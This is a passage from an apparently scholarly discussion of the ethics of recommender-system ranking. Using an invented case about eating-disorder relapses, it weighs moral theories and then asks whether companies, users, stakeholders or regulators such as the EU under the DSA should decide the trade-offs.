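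### Is causing harm worse than failing to help?

A simpler objection to the new ranking is that launching it makes five people ill, while keeping the old one only fails to entertain a million people.

Philippa Foot compared two rescues in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In one, a driver hurrying to save five people leaves another person to die elsewhere. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but most people accept the first rescue and reject the second. Warren Quinn's explanation, published in 1989, was that your life would not really be yours if others could harm you whenever they gained more than you lost.

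James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction reply that both men are so wicked that any difference is hard to see. Even if the distinction doesn't matter in this case, it could matter in others.

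If the distinction is sound, the company needs a much better reason to launch than benefits that outweigh the harms. But first we have to decide which side of the distinction a recommender falls on.

One can reasonably argue that a recommender allows harm rather than doing it. If a dieting video harms a viewer, somebody else made the video and the viewer chose to keep watching. We usually hold that another person's free choice limits our responsibility for what follows.

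In *Communicative justice and the distribution of attention*, an essay based on a 2023 lecture, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes passive from active amplification. A noticeboard amplifies voices passively by bringing an audience together, while a recommender amplifies them actively by choosing which posts to show to which people. Lazar also argues that platforms cannot be neutral, because every design encourages some kinds of communication and discourages others.

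The second argument is weaker than it seems, because a librarian who has to put some books on the front table doesn't harm everyone who would have been better off with a different book. The argument from active selection is better. The recommender sends a particular woman a video she didn't ask for, because it predicts that she will watch it. Her choice to watch also does less to excuse the company if her illness makes it hard for her to stop.

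Harm often comes from many videos together rather than from any one. Lazar imagines a man trapped in a tank while a thousand people each press a button that adds one litre of water. He will drown if the tank holds more than 700 litres. Each litre makes little difference, but the tank collects them all and he drowns. In another version, each press has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a switch that drowns him, so a thousand presses give about a 63% chance that he dies. Lazar compares the platform to the tank. A hundred people may each post a harmless clip about dieting, but the feed delivers them all to one viewer. Lazar concludes that platforms should reduce the reach of such posts without punishing the people who posted them.

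A recommender that shows a vulnerable viewer dieting clips she didn't ask for does harm in the ordinary sense. It comes closer to allowing harm when it returns what she searched for or shows posts from an account she follows. A designer who accepts the distinction between doing and allowing harm would penalize harm from recommendations more heavily than the same harm from posts people asked for. X already applies stricter checks to strangers' posts than to posts from followed accounts.

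Suppose the harmful ranking is already running, and the company has a safer but duller replacement. Quinn's train example suggests that the company does more than allow harm if it changes nothing. A train on automatic control is carrying rescuers to save five people, and the person in the cab sees someone trapped on the track but doesn't brake. Quinn counts this as harming, because the person in the cab wants the train to keep moving and uses its motion for the rescue. A company that leaves its ranking on because it wants the engagement is in a similar position, and a limit that applies only to launches would not cover it.

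### Rights as limits

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, we may not violate one person's rights even to prevent more violations elsewhere, because that would use some people as tools for the benefit of others. If the new ranking violates the five users' rights, two million enjoyable minutes a day cannot justify it.

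Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, use the difference between welfare and rights to sort the ethical problems that researchers had identified. They also separate immediate harm from exposure to risk:

| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower welfare | Inappropriate content | Recommendations that users cannot understand |
| Violated rights | Unfair treatment, loss of autonomy | Loss of privacy, effects on society |

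The second column matters because exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if the harm never occurs. In an example from Milano and colleagues, a patient whose doctor treats him negligently has a complaint even if he recovers. In the invented case, the company may therefore wrong all 2,000 vulnerable users, not only the five who relapse.

If people have a right not to be exposed to any risk, a company could hardly recommend anything, because even a cookery video or a news story might upset or frighten someone. Rights theorists therefore have to say how much risk a right permits. Once they compare a small risk with a large benefit, they are doing some of the weighing that rights were supposed to rule out. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to prevent a catastrophe.

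The map by Milano and colleagues helps a company notice problems but does not rank them. It also reflects a gap in the research they reviewed, most of which considered only the person who receives a recommendation and neglected creators and the rest of society.

People who make dieting videos may also claim rights, but Lazar argues that freedom of expression mainly protects people from interference. A state interferes with someone by fining them for a video. They have a weaker complaint against a platform that demotes the video, because it is giving them less help in reaching an audience. Someone who has built up an audience in good faith still has a legitimate interest in keeping it.

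Rights-based theories imply a cap on harm, as Scanlon's view does. But people can usually waive their rights, so an adult could agree to see material above the cap.

### Autonomy and manipulation

Autonomy means governing your own life. It matters in the invented case because the five users themselves would be watching the videos, and some might object if the company stopped them.

Harry Frankfurt argued in his influential paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug, he acts against his own will. A woman who has recovered from anorexia may similarly want to watch a dieting video but also want not to act on that desire. If so, a video platform respects her autonomy by helping her avoid the video.

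Another woman with anorexia may want to watch and be glad of that desire. By Frankfurt's test she acts of her own free will, even if the illness produced both desires. Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a second-order desire should count as what a person really wants, since it is just one more desire. Frankfurt's account gives a company good reason to take "show me less of this" seriously, but it is a poor guide when an illness has shaped which desires someone endorses.

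A feed can also undermine autonomy by manipulating people, which means getting around their judgement, often by exploiting a weakness, rather than persuading them with reasons they can weigh. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation works by hidden influence. A rough test is whether the influence still works after users are told how it works. "We chose this film because you liked the director's last one" would probably pass this test, while "We chose this clip because you find it hard to stop at this hour" would probably fail it.

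Many philosophers think manipulation requires intentions, which a ranking model doesn't have. Under Lazar's broader definition, a platform can manipulate a whole population without meaning to. The company's intentions matter under either definition. If it learns that its ranking works by exploiting compulsive viewing and keeps the ranking for that reason, the effect is no longer accidental.

Milano and colleagues discuss the anthropologist Nick Seaver's comparison of recommenders to traps. A trap works through the animal's own choices, so the person who sets it must understand what the prey wants. The comparison explains why a user's choice to watch something is not a complete defence of the recommender, but it exaggerates the power of a feed that most people close without difficulty.

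### Mill and paternalism

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He thought that adults usually know their own circumstances best and that they develop judgement by using it. If the company hid all dieting videos from the 2,000 users, it might take recipes away from someone who is managing her recovery well.

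Mill made an exception for people who don't know about a danger. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he may usually decide for himself whether to cross. This suggests that a company should warn adults about a risk and let them choose.

Mill was also mainly concerned with force and social pressure, and demoting a video that people can still find by searching is much milder than banning it. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a company can infer that a user has an eating disorder and research shows that dieting videos make such people worse. They ask whether the company may refuse to show her dieting videos she has asked for, and whether it must, but they leave the question open.

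Secrecy makes paternalism worse. In an example from the literature on Scanlon, officials have to remove hazardous waste from a town. If they warn everyone, a few people will come to look and damage their lungs. If they work in secret, fewer people will be hurt, but nobody will have a chance to stay away. Most contractualists think the officials should give the warning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that everyone has reason to object when officials hide information because those officials consider the public incompetent. The same objection applies to a secret filter for vulnerable users, even if it prevents more relapses than a visible setting would.

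The company cannot avoid paternalism by making no choices for its users, because it has to put something first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this point about defaults in general in *Nudge* (2008), and Milano and colleagues make it about recommenders. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. Lazar grants that such a feed has one advantage, since the platform does not judge what is worth seeing. But users have to do all the filtering, and the platform gives up any chance to direct their attention to something valuable.

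This does not make every kind of influence acceptable. Users can see and reverse an open default, but not a hidden one. The company also has to be honest about its purpose, because a default that keeps people watching for the sake of advertising is not paternalism.

User control has drawbacks, even though it seems to solve the problem. Milano and colleagues argue that it can shift responsibility to people who lack the time or skill to protect themselves. It can also reveal sensitive information. For example, a woman who asks for fewer dieting videos gives the company a clue that she may have had an eating disorder.

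### Children

Mill explicitly excluded children from his principle. Their judgement is still developing, so the argument that people know their own good best is weakest for them. A 12-year-old also has less experience than an adult of what a feed does to her, and less control over the rest of her life.

Autonomy can also be a reason for restrictions. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, so adults should not close off choices before children are old enough to make them. A relapse at 13 can make a girl miss a year of school and damage her health for life. If three of the five people in the invented case are children, the company can hardly defend the launch by saying that they chose to watch.

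Paternalism is easier to justify for children, but the company still has to show that a restriction helps, since safeguards can backfire. The company should also leave more to the child's judgement as she grows older, because a 17-year-old is nearly an adult.

### Attention and capabilities

So far the benefits have all been enjoyable minutes. Some philosophers ask what else a feed distributes, and to whom.

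Lazar treats attention as a scarce good that platforms share out, so its distribution is a matter of justice. He borrows from Rawls, who argued that people with similar talent and motivation should have a similar chance of getting a job. Speakers should likewise have a fair opportunity to reach an audience, whatever their race or sex. But nobody has a claim to any particular viewer's attention, so a maker of fitness videos could not object if a platform stopped recommending the videos to people recovering from anorexia.

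Lazar wants audiences to get accurate information, entertainment and the chance to act together, and he gives special weight to groups that society already disadvantages. He also thinks platforms should share out burdens fairly. For example, a platform that relies on people to block their abusers leaves the work of stopping abuse to the victims.

Lazar argues that a ranking should do more than avoid harm. But he prioritises neither speakers nor audiences, and he does not specify how to weigh one group's interests against the other's. A company would also need to judge which posts serve people's interests, and Lazar accepts that it is doubtful whether private companies have the right to make that judgement for everyone.

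In their capability approach, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum assess what people are actually able to do and be, such as live in good health, learn or take part in politics. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and holds that everyone should have at least a threshold level of each, and that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. In the invented case, this view favours a cap, because the relapses push five people below the threshold for health, while two minutes of amusement lift nobody above a threshold.

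The usual objection is that someone has to decide which capabilities go on the list. Sen declined to fix a list because he thought the public should discuss what belongs on it. Milano and colleagues raise a similar objection to Rodriguez and Watkins's proposal to build recommenders that help people flourish. They point out that after thousands of years, philosophers have not settled what a good human life is. But people can agree that an eating disorder is bad without settling that question.

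Value-sensitive design is a method rather than a theory of right and wrong. Designers identify everyone a product affects, find out what matters to them, and build and test the product accordingly. Stray and colleagues applied it to recommenders. They combined several existing lists of values and had about 40 people from companies, universities and other organisations rate and discuss them. A company using the method would notice conflicts, for example between protecting a user's health and not trying to guess her medical history, but it would still have to decide how many minutes of enjoyment justify a relapse.

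### What each theory means for the ranking

The table shows what supporters of each view would probably do in the invented case, assuming that the 2,000 vulnerable users bear all the risk.

| View | Launch? | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes, if the extra minutes are much better than what they replace | Penalty |
| Prioritarian | Only if the benefit is still larger after extra weight for the worse off | Larger penalty for vulnerable viewers, or strict priority |
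| Scanlon | No | Cap on harm to each person |
| Ex ante contractualist | No | Cap on each person's risk |
| Causing harm is worse | Not without a far better reason | Larger penalty or cap for unrequested posts |
| Rights | No, if the risk is above what the right permits | Cap that adults can waive |
| Autonomy | Only if users know the risk and can avoid it | User control |
| Capabilities | No | Cap that keeps everyone above a threshold |

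Most of the disagreement disappears if the company can separate the vulnerable users from the rest. If it gives the new ranking to everyone except those 2,000, it prevents all five relapses and loses only 0.2% of the benefit. Supporters of every view in the table would prefer this to launching for everyone, although those who value autonomy would want the 2,000 to have a say.

A classifier would make mistakes, but the theories would still agree even if it made quite a lot of them. If it finds all 2,000 harmed users and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 12,000 people miss the extra minutes. By the original calculation, that loses 8.7 million units of welfare and prevents 17.5 million units of harm, so even a utilitarian would accept it.

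They would still disagree about how the company should find the 2,000. It could infer users' medical histories from what they watch and filter the feeds of those it identifies without telling them. Or it could ask everyone whether they want fewer dieting videos, although few people use such settings. Someone who agrees with Mill would ask the adults, and a utilitarian would ask only if enough of them were likely to answer.

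## Who should decide the trade-off?

The company now decides how to protect vulnerable users and how much enjoyment other people may lose as a result. Each user, all the groups that a feed affects, or the state could make these decisions instead.

### The company

Companies have the data and can act quickly. An engineer can test a new weight in two weeks and reverse it within an afternoon, while a law takes years to pass and longer to amend. Companies also have some reason to treat users well, because users can leave.

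A simulation in Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, shows how strong that reason is. A shop's recommender suggests the most profitable items among those with a predicted rating above a threshold. With the threshold at 4.9, customers like what they see, but the shop has few profitable items to choose from. At 3.0, it can suggest very profitable items, but customers reject many of them. Profit is highest at 4.5, so the shop's self-interest keeps quality fairly high, though lower than customers would choose.

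This protection works only if people reject what is bad for them. Someone who keeps watching tempting videos and later regrets it gives the company no sign of that regret, and people affected by a service they don't use cannot leave it. Outsiders also rarely learn how a company made its choice. The public knows why Facebook chose a weaker demotion of harmful posts only because reporters obtained internal documents.

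Burke and colleagues cite research in which people working on fairness in machine learning said they had little freedom to consult the groups their systems affect, even when they thought doing so would be valuable.

Competition limits well-meaning companies too. A company that hides toxic posts when its rivals don't may lose users' time to them, so it could have reason to welcome a rule that applies to every company.

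### Giving users the weights

A user who sets the weights herself needs no company to guess what she values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X. It uses the same 19 values as the study of X by Epstein and colleagues, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1:

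score = sum of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.25 and power −1. A post about neighbours rebuilding a school scores 5 for caring and 0 for everything else, so its total is 5. An executive's boast about a takeover scores 6 for achievement and 4 for power, so its total is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The formula works like a company's value model, but it adds up the values expressed in the post instead of predicted clicks.

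The researchers tested whether people could tell the difference. In the first experiment, 141 Americans compared two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They correctly told the two apart in 76.1% of trials. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% of the time if they had moved more than one.

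These figures overstate how well people recognised their feeds, because guessing alone gives 50%. If people guessed whenever they saw no difference, those who moved several sliders actually recognised their feed in only about 23% of trials. Yet the feeds had changed a great deal. Among people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order was almost unrelated to X's. Users who cannot see what their settings do have little way of correcting them.

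Each experiment lasted a single session, so neither tested whether people would enjoy the new feed more or keep using it. The system could only rearrange posts that X had already selected.

Sliders require people to think in terms of abstract values. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A Bluesky user might ask for thoughtful posts by climate policy experts and no party politics. A language model turns this into a list of sources and criteria, collects posts, scores them against the criteria, and ranks them by the user's preferred mix of relevance, recency and popularity. The user can inspect and edit every step.

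Fifteen Bluesky users tried the system over several weeks. They found new things to read and filtered out posts they considered irrelevant or toxic. Building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found a strain.

### Do people use such controls?

Most people don't use the controls that platforms give them over their feeds. On most platforms only a few percent of users click "see less", and Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, note that few people build a custom feed even where the platform allows it. They argue that to use existing tools, people have to notice that a feed has drifted, remember that a setting exists and find it, all while an engaging video is playing.

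Their own browser extension, Compass, asks people about their preferences while they watch. If someone watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, Compass suggests a preference to avoid video games. It then acts on the preference by simulating viewing in the background, so that YouTube's recommender learns from it, and by inserting or removing videos directly.

Fifteen people from a university used YouTube Shorts on a computer for ten days. Eight had Compass, and the other seven could set the same kinds of preferences but received no prompts.

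| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The figure of 0.14 means that the seven people without prompts made one change between them in ten days. They were volunteers in a study of feed controls, so ordinary users would probably make even fewer changes. The difference in what people saw is less certain than the difference in how often they adjusted their preferences, because the groups were tiny and the feeds of people without prompts started from a much lower level and improved faster, though they never caught up.

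If hardly anyone changes a control, whoever chose the default still makes the decision. Prompting users to choose reduces this problem, but someone has to design the prompts, and a company could time them to get the answers it prefers.

### Choices that affect other people

Individual choice is most attractive when the consequences fall on the person choosing. If a man wants an hour of cat videos after work, nobody else has much reason to object. But if he asks for posts that call his immigrant neighbours criminals, the neighbours have to live with what he comes to believe. A person whose home address appears in a post cannot protect herself by changing her own settings.

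Better controls may even make this worse. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated wishes still contained about as much hostility towards the other political side.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limits on how far people may shape their feeds. For example, a platform could stop users from reducing a value's presence below what most other users see, so nobody could completely mute a value such as tolerance. It could also use bridging to add posts that express opposing values. Both ideas take part of the decision away from the user and require somebody else to set the limit.

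### Bringing in everyone affected

Engineers usually judge a recommender by what it does for the person who receives the recommendations. Burke and colleagues propose judging it separately for each group it affects, which they call multistakeholder evaluation. It has four stages:

1. Identify the groups, starting with the company, its users and the people who supply the items. These can then point to others.
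2. Ask each group what it values, and turn the answers into specific goals.
3. Choose a measure for each goal, and check with the group that it captures what they meant.
4. If the company needs a single verdict, decide how to combine the measures.

Their main example is a hypothetical music streaming service:

| Group | Goals | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Artists and songwriters | Income, recognition | Royalties, places on playlists |
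| Record label | Income, new markets | Revenue, trends in listening |
| Streaming service | Income, loyal customers | Revenue, retention |
| Listeners | Enjoyment, well-being, personal development | Ratings, knowledge of music |
| Concert venues | Income, planning | Ticket sales |

An artist might want the service to help build an audience. To measure this, the service first defines the artist's existing audience as everyone who plays their songs more than a certain number of times a month. It then counts other listeners who received a recommendation for one of the artist's songs and played it to the end:

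audience-building score = such new listeners ÷ existing audience

A singer with 200 regular listeners and 50 new ones scores 0.25, while a star with 2 million regular listeners and 100,000 new ones scores 0.05. The service has introduced far more people to the star, but the singer has gained more relative to her existing audience. In the third stage, the artists could point out that the measure is flawed because someone may play a song to the end while washing up and never think of it again.

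The fourth stage is the hardest. Suppose the service is comparing two new rankings, with these invented results:

| | Listener satisfaction | Audience-building score for little-known artists | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 82 | 0.03 | 104 |
| Ranking B | 79 | 0.12 | 98 |

The service could give each measure a weight, or set minimums for some measures and maximise another. If it requires satisfaction of at least 79 and revenue of at least 97, and then maximises the score for little-known artists, it picks B. If it requires satisfaction of at least 79 and an artists' score of at least 0.03, and then maximises revenue, it picks A. Both rules guarantee every group something, but the group whose measure is maximised gets as much as the other groups' minimums allow.

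Burke and colleagues also describe learning the rule from people's judgements. Experts compare pairs of results and say which is better overall, and a model infers the trade-offs from their choices. Nobody has to name a weight, but the trade-offs then depend on which experts are chosen.

Letting the groups vote doesn't remove the difficulty. With a million listeners and a thousand artists, the listeners outvote the artists if each person gets one vote. If each group gets one vote instead, an artist has a thousand times the influence of a listener. Involving both groups could still improve decisions, because engineers who have never spoken to a singer may not know that she cares about finding an audience.

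There is a practical risk as well. If the service tells artists exactly how it measures success, some will manipulate the measure.

### Choosing a feed for someone else

People may choose differently when they are thinking about somebody else. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 designed a news feed for an invented person. Each participant picked a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a 21-year-old conservative, then ranked real Facebook posts from a set of 15, removed the ones they didn't want, and explained why.

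Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthy sources as a guiding value, while only five mentioned entertainment. Many also wanted a balance of views. The feeds they designed put reliable sources near the top, and were less similar to a feed ranked by total engagement than random orderings were. They mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement-ranked feed did, which is some evidence against the fear that people would design echo chambers.

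The values sometimes conflicted. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up anger between the parties. Others allowed some entertainment but not insults.

Four of the twenty participants produced something close to an engagement-based feed. Two of them wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust. The other two did so on purpose because they imagined themselves as the company, and one described the goal as getting people "to stay on the website as long as possible". Users and people who run platforms may therefore disagree partly because of their jobs.

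The study provides little evidence of how common these views are. Kim and colleagues wanted to study people whose behaviour differs from their stated wishes, so they excluded four people who showed no such difference. Explaining themselves to an interviewer may also have encouraged participants to give high-minded answers. And because the reader was invented, participants faced no complaints from that reader if the feed was dull.

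### What European law requires

Governments can represent people who never use a platform, and they can bind all competitors at once. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed attempt to do this. Its strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to mental health, children, elections and fundamental rights, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. Platforms must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Under Article 38, they must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like. A chronological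 feed of followed accounts or a list of videos popular in the user's country can meet this requirement.

The law requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling but does not make it the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep users' choice of feed, because Facebook and Instagram had been returning people to the profiled feed after they switched away from it.

The DSA doesn't specify how much benefit justifies how much harm. The company makes the first judgement and the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews it. TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how difficult the review can be. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok recognises the danger of repeated exposure to similar videos, even when each video follows its rules. But TikTok rates this danger only as part of a broad category that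 also includes dangerous challenges and long hours of use, and concludes that the risk is "Medium" once its safeguards are in place.

As evidence, TikTok reports how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this cannot show whether the safeguard against repetition works, because it covers videos TikTok does not remove. The report also doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. To check this, a regulator would need to know how often users receive runs of similar videos and how long the runs last.

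### Action against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission issued a series of preliminary findings. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can respond before any final decision or fine.

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
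| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the For You feed |

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm its users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks constantly rewarding people with new videos can put them on "autopilot". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". It could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide revenue, or about $11 billion if the parent company reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

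Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) covers the July finding against Meta. Despite the word "demands" in the title, the finding is preliminary and doesn't compel Meta to change anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, puts the largest possible fine at $12 billion.

The November finding concerns recommendations most directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) welcomes the case but wants binding rules on design instead of quick fixes. She cites Amnesty International research in which the feed drew children who watched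 videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content.

The Commission has also proposed two new laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The proposal for the Digital Fairness Act was published on 11 November, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

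The Digital Fairness Act would give people an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc (*Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The Compass experiment supports her objection, since people who had to remember a control almost never used it. The Commission seems to accept this argument in its case against TikTok. In *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a law firm's commentary, Barhebréus reads the February finding as a call to redesign the core features instead of relying on optional controls.

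The Commission estimates that the new measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per person in the EU. The estimate covers much more than feeds, and it includes the value of lost time, which depends on what people would otherwise have done with that time.

### American juries and bills

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, so courts have taken on some of the same questions. In the first trial over addictive design, a 20-year-old woman argued that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, with Meta 70% responsible, and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case over whether it had misled the public about how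 safe its apps were for children.

A $6 million verdict is trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims are pending. Two thousand such verdicts would cost $12 billion, as much as the largest fine the EU could impose on Meta.

Juries see internal documents that the public doesn't, and they have no stake in the company's revenue. But they hear at length from one person who suffered and not from the many who enjoyed the same feature. A verdict also comes years after the harm, and engineers can't tell from it which design would have been acceptable.

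The Kids Online Safety Act would set a standard in advance. Its sponsors are Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who also demanded answers from TikTok about its safeguard test. The Senate passed a version of the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. Under that version, platforms would have to take reasonable care to keep their design features from contributing to harms to minors such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Minors could also opt out of personalised recommendations. The House did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended, and the sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

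### Chronological feeds or better ones

Some governments have chosen a simpler rule. Laws in New York and California restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, which in practice favours chronological feeds. Australia is also moving towards chronological defaults, and since December 2025 it has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

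A chronological default is easy to check. A regulator can see whether the newest post comes first, without access to the model's weights. This default also prevents the company from exploiting what it knows about a teenager.

But a chronological feed has its own faults. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, it showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. It also makes little sense on an app such as TikTok, where people mostly watch videos by strangers.

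The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends regulating what a feed is designed to achieve instead of banning personalisation. Its main proposals are:

- Platforms should disclose what data their recommenders use, how they weight it, and which measures they use to judge their own product teams.
- Users should have a choice of feeds, including one designed for their long-term value, meaning what they would want on reflection. Minors should get such a feed by default.
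- Platforms should run long-term holdout experiments and publish the results, with independent auditors checking them.

The third proposal would give outsiders the evidence they most lack. It also has the same problem as TikTok's safeguard test, so a law could exempt safeguards against serious harm from the holdout requirement.

The second proposal depends on a measure of long-term value that nobody has yet perfected. If the law lets companies define long-term value, they may choose retention. If a regulator defines it, companies will train their systems to do well on that definition, whether or not users benefit. A chronological default is a cruder rule but much harder to evade. *Better Feeds* offers more to users if regulators can check compliance, but so far they have struggled to do this even with TikTok's written risk assessment.

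### Free expression

A law that regulates ranking may restrict speech even if it bans no posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. If so, a government that dictates the order needs a strong justification.

The Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Oddly, a company that demotes insults because it disapproves of them could then have a stronger claim to protection than one that ranks purely by predicted clicks.

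Treating recommendations as a company's speech can also expose the company to liability. Section 230, an American law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law did not protect TikTok from a claim over videos its algorithm had recommended to a ten-year-old girl who died, because the recommendations were TikTok's own expression.

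Users also have an interest in this decision. Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the Kids Online Safety Act would lead cautious companies to hide lawful posts about sexuality or mental health. The EU's case on rabbit holes could have a similar effect, because a company facing a fine of billions might demote all videos about sadness, even though they are legal and some of them help people.

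This objection is more serious for some rules than for others. A rule that turns off autoplay treats every video alike, so it gives a government little power over opinions. A limit on runs of sad videos requires someone to decide which videos are sad, but it leaves them all available. An order to demote "harmful" posts in general would be far more dangerous, because the next government might count criticism of itself as harmful.

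### Acting on weak evidence

Opponents of regulation can also point out that researchers have found feeds to have little effect on average well-being. A law based on such weak evidence of harm might take something valuable from millions of people and protect hardly anyone.

The objection is strong against sweeping rules, such as a ban on personalised feeds for all adults, but weaker against rules that would produce better evidence. Companies hold most of the data, and they can delay regulation by publishing nothing if legislators wait for proof that only the companies can supply.

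Researchers can also test the effects of some laws. If a law sets an age limit, they can compare teenagers just below it with those just above it, who are otherwise much alike, as long as someone collects the data from the start. Sharing between friends would make the comparison less clear, because a 15-year-old without an account may still watch videos on a 16-year-old classmate's phone.

### Splitting the decision

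No single party has to make the whole decision. With dieting videos, for example, an adult can decide whether she wants them, provided that the app prompts her at a sensible moment and doesn't hide the setting in a menu. The company can work out which clips count as dieting videos and how to spread them through a feed. People who have recovered from eating disorders, and clinicians who treat these disorders, are better placed than engineers to say which clips are dangerous and whether a filter would also remove helpful ones. The state can require a safe default for children and make the company publish how many users still receive long runs of such videos.

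This division gives the state the power to set minimums and demand evidence, but little say over the order of individual posts. It doesn't settle the hardest cases, such as an adult with anorexia who asks for dieting videos and is glad to get them. Her choice conflicts with the clinicians' advice, and someone still has to decide which prevails. If the company does nothing, her choice prevails by default.
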